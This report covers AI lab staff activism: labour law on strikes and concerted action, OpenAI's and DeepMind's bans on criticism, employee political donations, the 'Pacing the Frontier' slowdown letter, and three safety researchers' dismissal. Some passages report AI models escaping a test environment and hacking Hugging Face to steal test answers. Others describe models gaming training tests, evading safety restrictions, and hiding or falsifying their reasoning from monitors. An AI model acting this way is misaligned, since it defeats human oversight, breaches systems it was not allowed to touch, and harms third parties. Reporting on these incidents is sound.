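A research strike would bring a different risk, because an employer does not have to accept partial work. In the 1980s, council staff in Tower Hamlets refused to answer councillors' enquiries but did the rest of their work. In Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets (1989), the Court of Appeal held that the council could withhold all of their pay, as it had warned them it would. Google could give researchers the same warning if they maintained Gemini but refused to improve it.

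### Acting together under US law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". US lawyers call this concerted activity, and it does not require a union, a ballot or the employer's permission. In NLRB v. Washington Aluminum (1962), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven non-union workers who were fired after walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop in Baltimore. The law protected their walkout because they had acted together over their working conditions.

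OpenAI employees who jointly complain about pay, hours or restrictive contracts are legally protected, though many may not know it. An employee who complains alone, without speaking for colleagues or trying to involve them, is usually not protected.

The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others on the employer's behalf. In NLRB v. Bell Aerospace (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managers who help to set company policy. Job titles do not determine who is protected, so a senior research scientist with no staff may be protected when a younger colleague who leads a team of five and decides what each of them works on is not.

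A frontier lab has many such team leaders, and they are often the people whose departure would hurt it most. Turner's main hope for stopping Google's Pentagon deal was Jeff Dean. As a senior executive, Dean would almost certainly have had no protection under the Act if Google had dismissed him for protesting. British recognition law has no equivalent blanket exclusion, so UTAW can argue for including managers at Wikimedia.

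Research strikes are riskier in the United States than full walkouts. US law generally protects employees who stop work completely, although the employer may hire permanent replacements. It does not protect employees who stay at work and draw their salaries but refuse some of their duties. OpenAI could therefore dismiss researchers for refusing to train a particular model, even if the law would have protected a full strike over the same complaint about working conditions.

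### What a US union could put on the table

If OpenAI's staff won union recognition, the company would have to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The words "other terms and conditions" make the list of compulsory subjects much longer than the British one. In Ford Motor v. NLRB (1979), for example, the Supreme Court held that the price of food in a factory canteen was a compulsory subject. As in Britain, neither side has to agree to the other's proposals.

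Other subjects are optional. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in NLRB v. Borg-Warner (1958). A union can raise an optional subject, but the employer can decline to discuss it, and the union may not hold up an agreement on everything else over it.

Bargaining over which customers to serve would almost certainly be optional. The leading case, First National Maintenance v. NLRB (1981), involved a company that supplied cleaners and other workers to nursing homes in New York. It ended an unprofitable contract with one home and dismissed about 35 employees there without negotiating with the union they had recently chosen. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the company had to bargain over the effects on staff, but not over the decision to end the contract.

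The court reasoned that employers should have to bargain over such a decision only if the benefit to labour relations outweighed the burden on the business. It saw even less reason to require bargaining over product design, advertising and finance, because those choices affect employment only indirectly. OpenAI's decision to sell a model to the Pentagon looks more like one of those choices than like the ending of the nursing-home contract, which put people out of work.

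A union could still bargain over a military contract's effects on employees. It might ask what happens to people who fail a security clearance, whether staff can transfer off the project, or how the company will support those who review violent material. It could also raise a right to refuse ethically objectionable work more easily than in Britain, because such a right concerns duties and discipline, which are ordinary working conditions. OpenAI's lawyers would probably reply that the right amounts to a veto over products, particularly if enough people used it to stop a project.

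### When AI safety is a working condition

The US National Labor Relations Act protects some protests about issues beyond the workplace. In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), the Supreme Court upheld employees' right to distribute a union newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a minimum-wage increase, even though they already earned more than the minimum. But the court also said that a political cause can be too weakly connected to employees' interests for the Act to apply.

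The National Labor Relations Act does not necessarily protect employees who raise concerns about other people's safety. In Waters of Orchard Park (2004), two nurses called a state hotline to report excessive heat in a nursing home. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that their call was not protected because they were worried about the residents rather than their own working conditions. On that reasoning, a letter warning that a new AI model could help terrorists build a weapon would probably be unprotected too, even if the warning were serious and well founded.

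Suppose instead that a lab cuts the time for safety tests from three weeks to three days. The testers work through two weekends and fear that managers will blame them for anything they miss, so they write a joint letter asking for a delay. The letter would probably be protected because it concerns workload and discipline, even though a delay would also benefit the public. Employees could likewise protest that automated AI research threatened their own jobs. They would have much weaker protection if they protested only that the research might endanger humanity.

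Employees can sensibly link the two kinds of concern, but the link has to be genuine and visible to readers. In Jefferson Standard (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The technicians were in a dispute over their contract, but the leaflets did not mention it. Lab employees who publicly call a product unsafe during a pay dispute, without mentioning the dispute, could lose their protection in the same way.

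The joint letter that OpenAI and Google employees signed in February 2026 was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, so federal labour law probably did not protect its signatories. But California, where OpenAI is based, forbids employers to control or punish employees' political activities. Signatories there could argue that a public appeal about government use of AI was political, though a company might answer that they were attacking its business decisions. Whistleblower laws may also protect employees who report certain dangers or violations of the law.

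Staff who object to restrictions on their speech have a simpler argument under federal labour law. A contractual ban on criticising the company is a term of employment, so employees can challenge it together without having to show that AI safety affects their jobs.

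## Campaigns against contracts that forbid criticism

Staff have had more success challenging the terms of their own employment than their employers' military contracts. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements that banned former employees from criticising it. In November 2026 Google said it would not enforce a similar ban against people who had left DeepMind. Each company gave way within about two weeks of the press reporting a former employee's story.

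### Secrets and opinions

A confidentiality clause forbids employees to reveal information the company keeps private, such as model designs or unpublished test results. A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism, and it can apply even when the criticism is fair and based on public facts.

A former researcher who reveals that a lab's newest model failed an unpublished safety test may breach confidentiality, even without criticising the lab. If the researcher instead links to a newspaper report about the test and calls the lab reckless, the post reveals no secret but may still breach a non-disparagement clause.

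The OpenAI and DeepMind clauses were harder to defend than some other restrictions because the companies put them in routine paperwork. Labs have reason to protect their secrets from competitors, and a promise not to criticise can be a fair bargain, for example when an employee accepts a large severance payment to settle a dispute.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of the company's future profits. The units vested over several years, after which employees thought of them as their own. But under the employment contract, employees who left would lose even vested units if they refused to sign a "general release", according to *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

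OpenAI's general release included a promise never to disparage the company, as well as what people usually understand a general release to be, a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job. The exit terms quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They could cover true statements, because a statement doesn't have to be false to be derogatory, as it does to be defamatory. Anyone who broke the agreement would owe OpenAI damages.

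The forum post argued that the ban might be invalid, because a company can't normally add a surprise term to a contract without giving something in return. OpenAI could have replied that employees had agreed from the start to sign a release. No court ruled on the question, and few departing employees would have wanted to risk their savings to test it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement. The *New York Times* later reported that he was prepared to give up about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox, including a term that forbade departing employees from revealing that they existed. This helps explain why current employees knew so little about what they would have to sign.

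Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested units and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested units and carried Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading every clause. Although OpenAI never carried out the threat, Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, said he had signed his exit agreement only to avoid losing his equity.

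On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees who had already agreed to it. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. These were probably individual settlements, and OpenAI did not say how many it had made. Confidentiality duties also stayed in force.

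OpenAI still decided who could take part in the organised sales where staff sold their units. In June CNBC reported that the company had agreed to treat current and former employees equally in these sales. Without that change, OpenAI could have left its critics with units they owned but could not sell.

### The four requests in "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and governments did not yet regulate many of AI's risks.

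The letter asked AI companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding vested pay. OpenAI had largely met this request before the letter appeared. Google met part of it more than two years later.

The signatories also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and has an anonymous hotline. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to give employees who manage safety risks an anonymous internal channel and to keep directors informed about the reports. The request is only partly met, because the law does not require companies to set up a channel to an independent organisation.

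Another request was for a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees could discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Former OpenAI staff now have much of this freedom. Hilton, Kokotajlo and two other signatories were among the twelve who opposed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Current employees have less freedom. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged disagreement.

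Finally, the letter asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Neither OpenAI nor Google has publicly agreed to this. It is the hardest request for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed and the company could not make the information secret again. But without a promise like this, an employee whose managers ignore a serious warning may have no safe way to make it public.

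### Why Sofia Liguori left DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, had not worked on military projects. She joined in 2023 and developed AI to route electricity through power grids more efficiently. She came to think of her work as "building the nice face of the devil", as she told Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*.

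Liguori learned more about Project Nimbus, Google's contract with the Israeli government, while she was on maternity leave during the war in Gaza. After returning in August 2025, she wrote to ask her team how they could work on "AI for good" without discussing it. By her account, a senior manager would not let her raise the subject at a team meeting. She then shared news articles in internal channels, and she says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language.

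In April 2026 Liguori signed the staff letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Google agreed its Pentagon contract anyway. Biddle reports that Liguori stopped working the day after the news and used sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned on 20 October. In her resignation letter, she wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would "have a net positive impact on society".

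In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she argued that AI systems may do the most harm when they work as designed, rather than when they fail or escape human control. She also objected that Google was supplying customers with the technology while giving up any power to monitor its use.

Liguori's non-disparagement clause was the obstacle to saying this. A duty of confidentiality would not have prevented her from saying it, because most of this is opinion about contracts that newspapers had already reported. She ignored the clause, spoke to the BBC and other outlets, and shared the employment agreement. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to be fired for her activism, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

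### What Google changed

Steinhorn said the clause barred employees from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind for life. The *Washington Post* examined a British employee's contract and found that the duty continued after the person left, with no expiry date (Spider's Web, *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania*, 2026).

Liguori's departure led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found similar terms. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion and that some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. Google has not disclosed how many people the clause binds.

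In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. A spokesperson said Google had recently removed the part of its standard contract that extended the ban beyond employment. New recruits will therefore be free to criticise Google once they leave, but the reported change does not lift the ban while they work there.

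| | OpenAI's exit agreement | DeepMind's employment contract |
|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving | On joining |
| How long the ban lasted | For life | No end date |
| Main threat | Loss of vested units | A lawsuit |
| Change to standard papers | OpenAI removed the clause | The ban now ends with the job |
| People who had already signed | Released, unless the promise was mutual | Google promised not to enforce the ban after they leave |

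Staff wanted Google to delete the clause from existing contracts too. One told the *Post*, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Google replied that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" (The A.V. Club, *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*) and pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns.

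On 1 December Steinhorn reported that the company was looking to amend existing contracts retroactively. No report by early December showed that it had done so.

An announcement gives former employees less security than a contract amendment. English courts can hold a company to a promise not to use its contractual rights if someone has relied on it, so an engineer who criticised Google after November would have a good defence. But companies can sometimes withdraw such promises for the future by giving reasonable notice, so someone who left in 2026 might not be protected if they spoke out in 2036. Google could remove the doubt with a short signed release, because it would be giving up a right and asking for nothing in return.

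### What the law protects whatever a contract says

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the information they reveal tends to show a wrong on the Act's list, and that revealing it is in the public interest. The list includes crimes, breaches of a legal duty, environmental damage and danger, in Britain or elsewhere, to anyone's health or safety.

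The law gives wide protection to workers who disclose information to their employer or an appropriate regulator. Workers who go to the press are protected only if they believe the information is substantially true and are not acting for personal gain. Normally, they must also have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Going public must also be reasonable in the circumstances.

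A DeepMind engineer with test results showing that a model often mistakes ambulances for military vehicles would have a strong case for giving them to a suitable regulator, and perhaps later to a newspaper. An engineer who told a newspaper that Google's military work was disgusting would have almost no protection, because the remark contains no information. The Act also does not protect disclosures that are themselves crimes, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to reveal classified work.

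In April 2026 the British government was consulting on new limits to confidentiality agreements. According to Clifford Chance's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026), the limits would also apply to non-disparagement clauses, but they concern harassment and discrimination. They would not help someone whose complaint is about a military contract.

US law forbids companies from stopping anyone who wants to report possible violations of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the commission that the company's agreements had done this, partly by requiring staff to get consent before speaking to federal authorities. Another federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected legal violation.

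California also limits non-disparagement terms that hide unlawful acts at work. Under SB 53, frontier developers cannot use contracts to stop employees who manage safety risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. The law does not give the same protection to people who take their warning to a newspaper.

Federal labour law comes closest to protecting ordinary criticism, as long as the criticism concerns working conditions. In McLaren Macomb (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a hospital had broken the law just by offering dismissed workers severance agreements with a broad ban on criticism. The ruling does not cover most supervisors, and the Board often reverses its own decisions when its membership changes.

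None of these British or American laws gives former employees a general right to publicly criticise their lab's conduct. Someone with Liguori's objections therefore depends mostly on what the contract allows, or on the company choosing not to enforce it.

### Whether DeepMind's clause was the strictest

Liguori told Steinhorn that she had done some research and found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive non-disparagement clause. This is hard to check because labs do not usually publish their employment contracts.

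The claim is wrong if it includes the recent past. OpenAI's ban also lasted for life, and its penalty was harsher. OpenAI could have cancelled a critic's units without going to court, and the critic would have had to sue to get them back. Google would have had to sue first and explain publicly why it was taking a former engineer to court for criticising its military work.

The claim is more plausible for 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both backed away from non-disparagement clauses by then. Anthropic had used them in some severance agreements, but in July 2024 it said that it had dropped them from its standard terms and would not enforce the old ones against people raising safety concerns.

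Meta, which also builds large AI models, has gone further than Google by enforcing such a clause. In March 2025 an arbitrator temporarily barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, from promoting her memoir about the company because of a promise in her 2017 severance agreement. That agreement was an individual settlement, so it is weak evidence about Meta's standard contracts, but the case shows that DeepMind's staff had good reason to worry about a clause that Google said it did not use.

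### Why these campaigns won concessions

A company loses very little by dropping a ban on criticism. OpenAI and Google did not have to sacrifice any revenue, and each said it had never used, or did not use, the power it was giving up. No customer would have punished either company for changing its employment contracts, whereas Google could have lost government business and the Pentagon's goodwill by refusing military work.

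A single employee can also defeat a ban on criticism by breaking it. After Liguori spoke, Google could either sue her, which would have drawn far more attention to her complaints, or show everyone that it would not enforce the clause. An employee cannot cancel a Pentagon contract this way, and even Turner thought that only a few people at Google might stop one by threatening to resign.

Evidence also made a difference. Piper could print the clause that let OpenAI cancel vested units, and the *Washington Post* could read a DeepMind contract, so the companies could not deny that the terms existed. In the military disputes, employees mostly feared uses they could not see, and managers could answer that the contracts were lawful and subject to human oversight.

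The demand also divided staff less. Employees who support military work may still dislike a lifelong ban on criticism, and so may those who worry mainly about AI escaping human control. At OpenAI, staff with vested units were also protecting their own wealth, as they had been in the campaign to bring Altman back. The company, for its part, would have found it harder to hire if it was known for threatening to cancel its employees' pay.

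These advantages might not help with a request that was harder for the companies to grant. The concessions mainly benefit former employees, who can tell the public only what they knew when they left. Employees who still work at a lab could describe its current models and customers, but neither company has promised them the same freedom to criticise.

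## Staff campaigns for AI regulation and slower development

In 2026 some AI lab employees tried to change the rules for all AI companies, as well as their own employers' decisions. Several OpenAI researchers gave money to candidates who support AI safety laws, while OpenAI's president was funding a network that had fought such laws. In July more than 1,100 employees of competing labs asked the US government to help make a coordinated slowdown in AI development possible.

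### Greg Brockman and Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates directly. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing from supporters including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support AI-friendly candidates from both parties. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns on the same issues and does not have to name its donors.

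*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that the main super PAC had raised $75.8 million by 30 June 2026. Four people supplied almost all of it. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the venture capital firm's founders, gave $25 million each, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

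The Brockmans had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future and had paid half of it by then. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* reported that they also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. A press figure of $50 million for the couple can therefore mean either their pledge or their combined gifts to both groups.

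The network has mainly opposed state AI laws, which it says create a confusing "patchwork" of rules. In 2025 it ran a $10 million campaign urging Congress to override them. The following year it spent about $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. Groups that favour such laws spent more than $19 million supporting him, but he narrowly lost.

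Leading the Future denies opposing all regulation. It says it supports federal rules and opposes policies that would stifle innovation. But Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so defeating state laws leaves companies with few rules in the meantime.

### How OpenAI distanced itself

In May 2026 employees complained to OpenAI's global affairs team about the company's links with the network. At a tense meeting, they pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to explain the relationship, one employee told Transformer. Staff were also disappointed that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

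On 28 May Build American AI backed a stricter Illinois bill but criticised its requirement for outside audits of the most capable models. The same day Brockman rejected claims that OpenAI was funding Leading the Future, saying the money came from him and his wife.

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), OpenAI said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that employees who donate speak for themselves. It said that it did not direct Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group represented its views. The company also criticised astroturfing, in which a paid campaign poses as a spontaneous public one.

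Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said employees who wanted to talk to politicians about safety could now use the statement to show congressional aides that the network did not speak for OpenAI. Jason Wolfe, who works on keeping AI systems under human control, also welcomed the statement.

In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had given employees a preview. The article draws on internal Slack messages and credits employees with winning a concession from Brockman. The statement did not limit Brockman's future donations.

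### Evidence of closer links

Some people inside the network described OpenAI's role differently. Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, told Transformer on 3 May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with the network's two leaders, Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto.

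Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded any part of the network and that Moffat and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. However, Leamer had said that Leading the Future funds his group, so the Brockmans' money could have reached it indirectly.

Lehane had also advised on creating the network. People in AI policy circles believe that he picked Vlasto to help lead it, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI says that Lehane was consulted at the start and is not currently involved. This is consistent with the 1 June statement, which describes the relationship in the present tense, but the statement does not mention that OpenAI's head of global affairs had helped set up the network.

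The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies". The evidence does not prove this, because Leamer may have been using OpenAI's name as shorthand for its president, Brockman, in which case the company gave no money. Even so, it matters that a senior figure in the network thought of Brockman's donation as the company's.

The network's policies also changed at about the same time as OpenAI's. After employees complained, OpenAI dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed the stricter SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it passed, and Leading the Future backed the RAISE Act after spending millions against Bores. OpenAI may have influenced these decisions, but the network also had little to gain from opposing laws that had already passed. Andreessen and Horowitz, who had given twice as much as the Brockmans, run a firm that has long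 argued against state AI laws.

The change of position in Illinois probably mattered more to employees than the statement, because it affected a law. Only the timing connects the change with their complaints.

### Employees' donations to Guardrails Alliance

By July, seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports tighter safety rules and was partly a response to Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of it. Fearn reports that Wolfe and two other researchers, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each, and that Guardrails expected at least three more employees to appear in later filings.

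Cerón Uribe gave another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores, and $28,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates. He had spent four years at OpenAI working on ways to limit AI's harm to society. He told WIRED that he feared this research "will have gone to waste" unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

The employees could not match Brockman's money. Guardrails had raised about $742,000 by 30 June, roughly a hundredth of what Leading the Future's main super PAC had. Guardrails spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores, according to Mission Local, but he lost. It is not clear that Leading the Future got good value either. Fortune (2026) found that AI companies had gained very little from their spending across 35 elections.

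The donors' jobs may matter more than the amount they gave. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the people with the best view of the risks were worried. If OpenAI's president tells a legislator that a safety law would be harmful, the legislator can now point to OpenAI researchers who donated to support such laws. Revanur also saw the donations as a sign that OpenAI's staff felt able to oppose their leaders openly.

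### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two OpenAI models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

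The letter does not specify the tools, but verification is one obvious need. If several labs agreed to stop AI systems from designing their successors for six months, each would want proof that the others had done so. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that some experts compare this with nuclear arms control.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir, shows that 867 people gave their names and 267 signed anonymously, listing only their employer.

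| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |
| Other companies | 18 | No estimate |

The percentages are estimates based on slightly later signature counts and staff numbers from LinkedIn, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They are rough, particularly for Google, whose signature count includes people outside DeepMind while its staff total seems to cover only DeepMind. Still, Anthropic's employees were clearly much more likely to sign than employees of the other companies.

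By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). It eventually included 394 OpenAI employees, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in October. That is more than four times the 93 OpenAI employees who signed the February letter about military uses of AI.

It was also a much safer letter to sign. The named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees and managers were lobbying the government together, so the letter is weak evidence that staff can make managers do something that managers oppose.

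Some signatories had opposed their managers on other matters. They include Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who both left DeepMind in October over its military work, and Wolfe and Steele, who had donated to Guardrails Alliance.

### Disagreements over the wording

The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". A colleague, Vie McCoy, signed but opposed a complete stop and promised to fight any permanent pause. Both could support preparing for a slowdown even if they disagreed about whether one was already necessary.

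Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, thought the letter played down the threat. He objected that the letter's phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to today's security failures or to AI wiping out humanity. He also doubted that the security measures and stronger oversight it mentioned would do much against an AI that could improve itself.

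Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because it let more people sign. However, a government could fund some research on monitoring and say it had done what the signatories asked. OpenAI had answered the February letter in much the same way.

### Why staff would turn to the government

Employees who persuade their own lab to slow down may only help its competitors. Suppose two labs are close to automating AI research. If both spend six months on safety work first, neither falls behind. If only one does, the other may take its customers and best researchers. Whatever its rival does, each lab is better off continuing, so both continue, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma.

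A law can solve this problem by making both labs wait. Trade unions have long used the same method. An employer that raises wages on its own may lose business to cheaper competitors, so unions also campaign for minimum wages that apply to all employers.

Labs could agree on a slowdown among themselves, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, mentioned this as one of the difficulties. Government involvement could give the labs legal cover, and they might trust an official inspector more than a competitor's assurances.

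The signatories asked for an international effort because a US law would not bind Chinese labs. Mowshowitz thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. Even that would be difficult, because many American policymakers fear that slowing down would let China take the lead.

A rule for the whole industry also suits employees who own shares, because it would probably delay revenue at every lab, not just their own. The request was only for tools, so supporting it required almost nothing of the companies in July.

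Labs should do what they can alone, despite competition. Altman said that OpenAI had paused its model training after the Hugging Face incident. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter but wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### The response from companies and Washington

OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI said that AI might one day advance so quickly that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the same need. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause development.

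The US government was intervening in AI releases at the time, but without clear rules. Beatrice Nolan reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. An executive order in June set up a voluntary process for companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. These measures did not give the labs a shared way to slow their research.

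On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to pace development together. They wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that such coordinated efforts were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe. The employees had asked the government, rather than the companies, to organise a slowdown.

In mid-September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for the industry to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea two days later and said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said he was not playing down the risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), but later in the month he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even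 with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

The order of events doesn't establish that the employees' letter prompted the chief executives' calls. Amodei had signed the letter himself, and by the day after its publication Altman was saying he had talked to the White House about the need to slow development. Employees and executives were also reacting to the same events, including the Hugging Face incident. The letter may have made it easier for the executives to speak, since they knew many of their own staff would approve.

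### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in tests.

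The sources described two technical problems. Labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating, sometimes by getting round safety restrictions. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the newest internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it, which makes the check less useful.

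Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was to keep the strongest models inside the labs and offer the public only products built with them. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety or said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

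Two dozen anonymous sources are enough to show that the debate was real, but not how many of the companies' thousands of employees shared these doubts. Mills did not report a petition or an agreed demand. A union or staff survey could have produced a count, though employees might still have hesitated to discuss unreleased models with outsiders.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. It had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

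Anthropic's objection to the internal-only option is strong. One of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company had never intended to release. Keeping such models private would stop the public from misusing them, but the labs' employees would still work with systems they could not reliably control, and outsiders would find it harder to know what those systems could do.

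## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on the safety of its models. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers say it punished them for putting safety first. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the question. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with an outside evaluator, and US whistleblower law gives employees little protection for such conversations.

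### METR and the Hugging Face investigation

The evaluator was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. METR says on its site that it has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and that these companies have also given it access to their models.

Companies have often put conditions on this access. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on one model, a nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. METR had more access to private information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also covered Anthropic, Google and Meta. METR (2026) protects what companies share by sorting it into six levels of confidentiality and letting only a few of its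 own staff see the most sensitive information.

After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI let METR investigate. Two METR employees spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR published the findings on 26 August and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR took no payment and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack, according to METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

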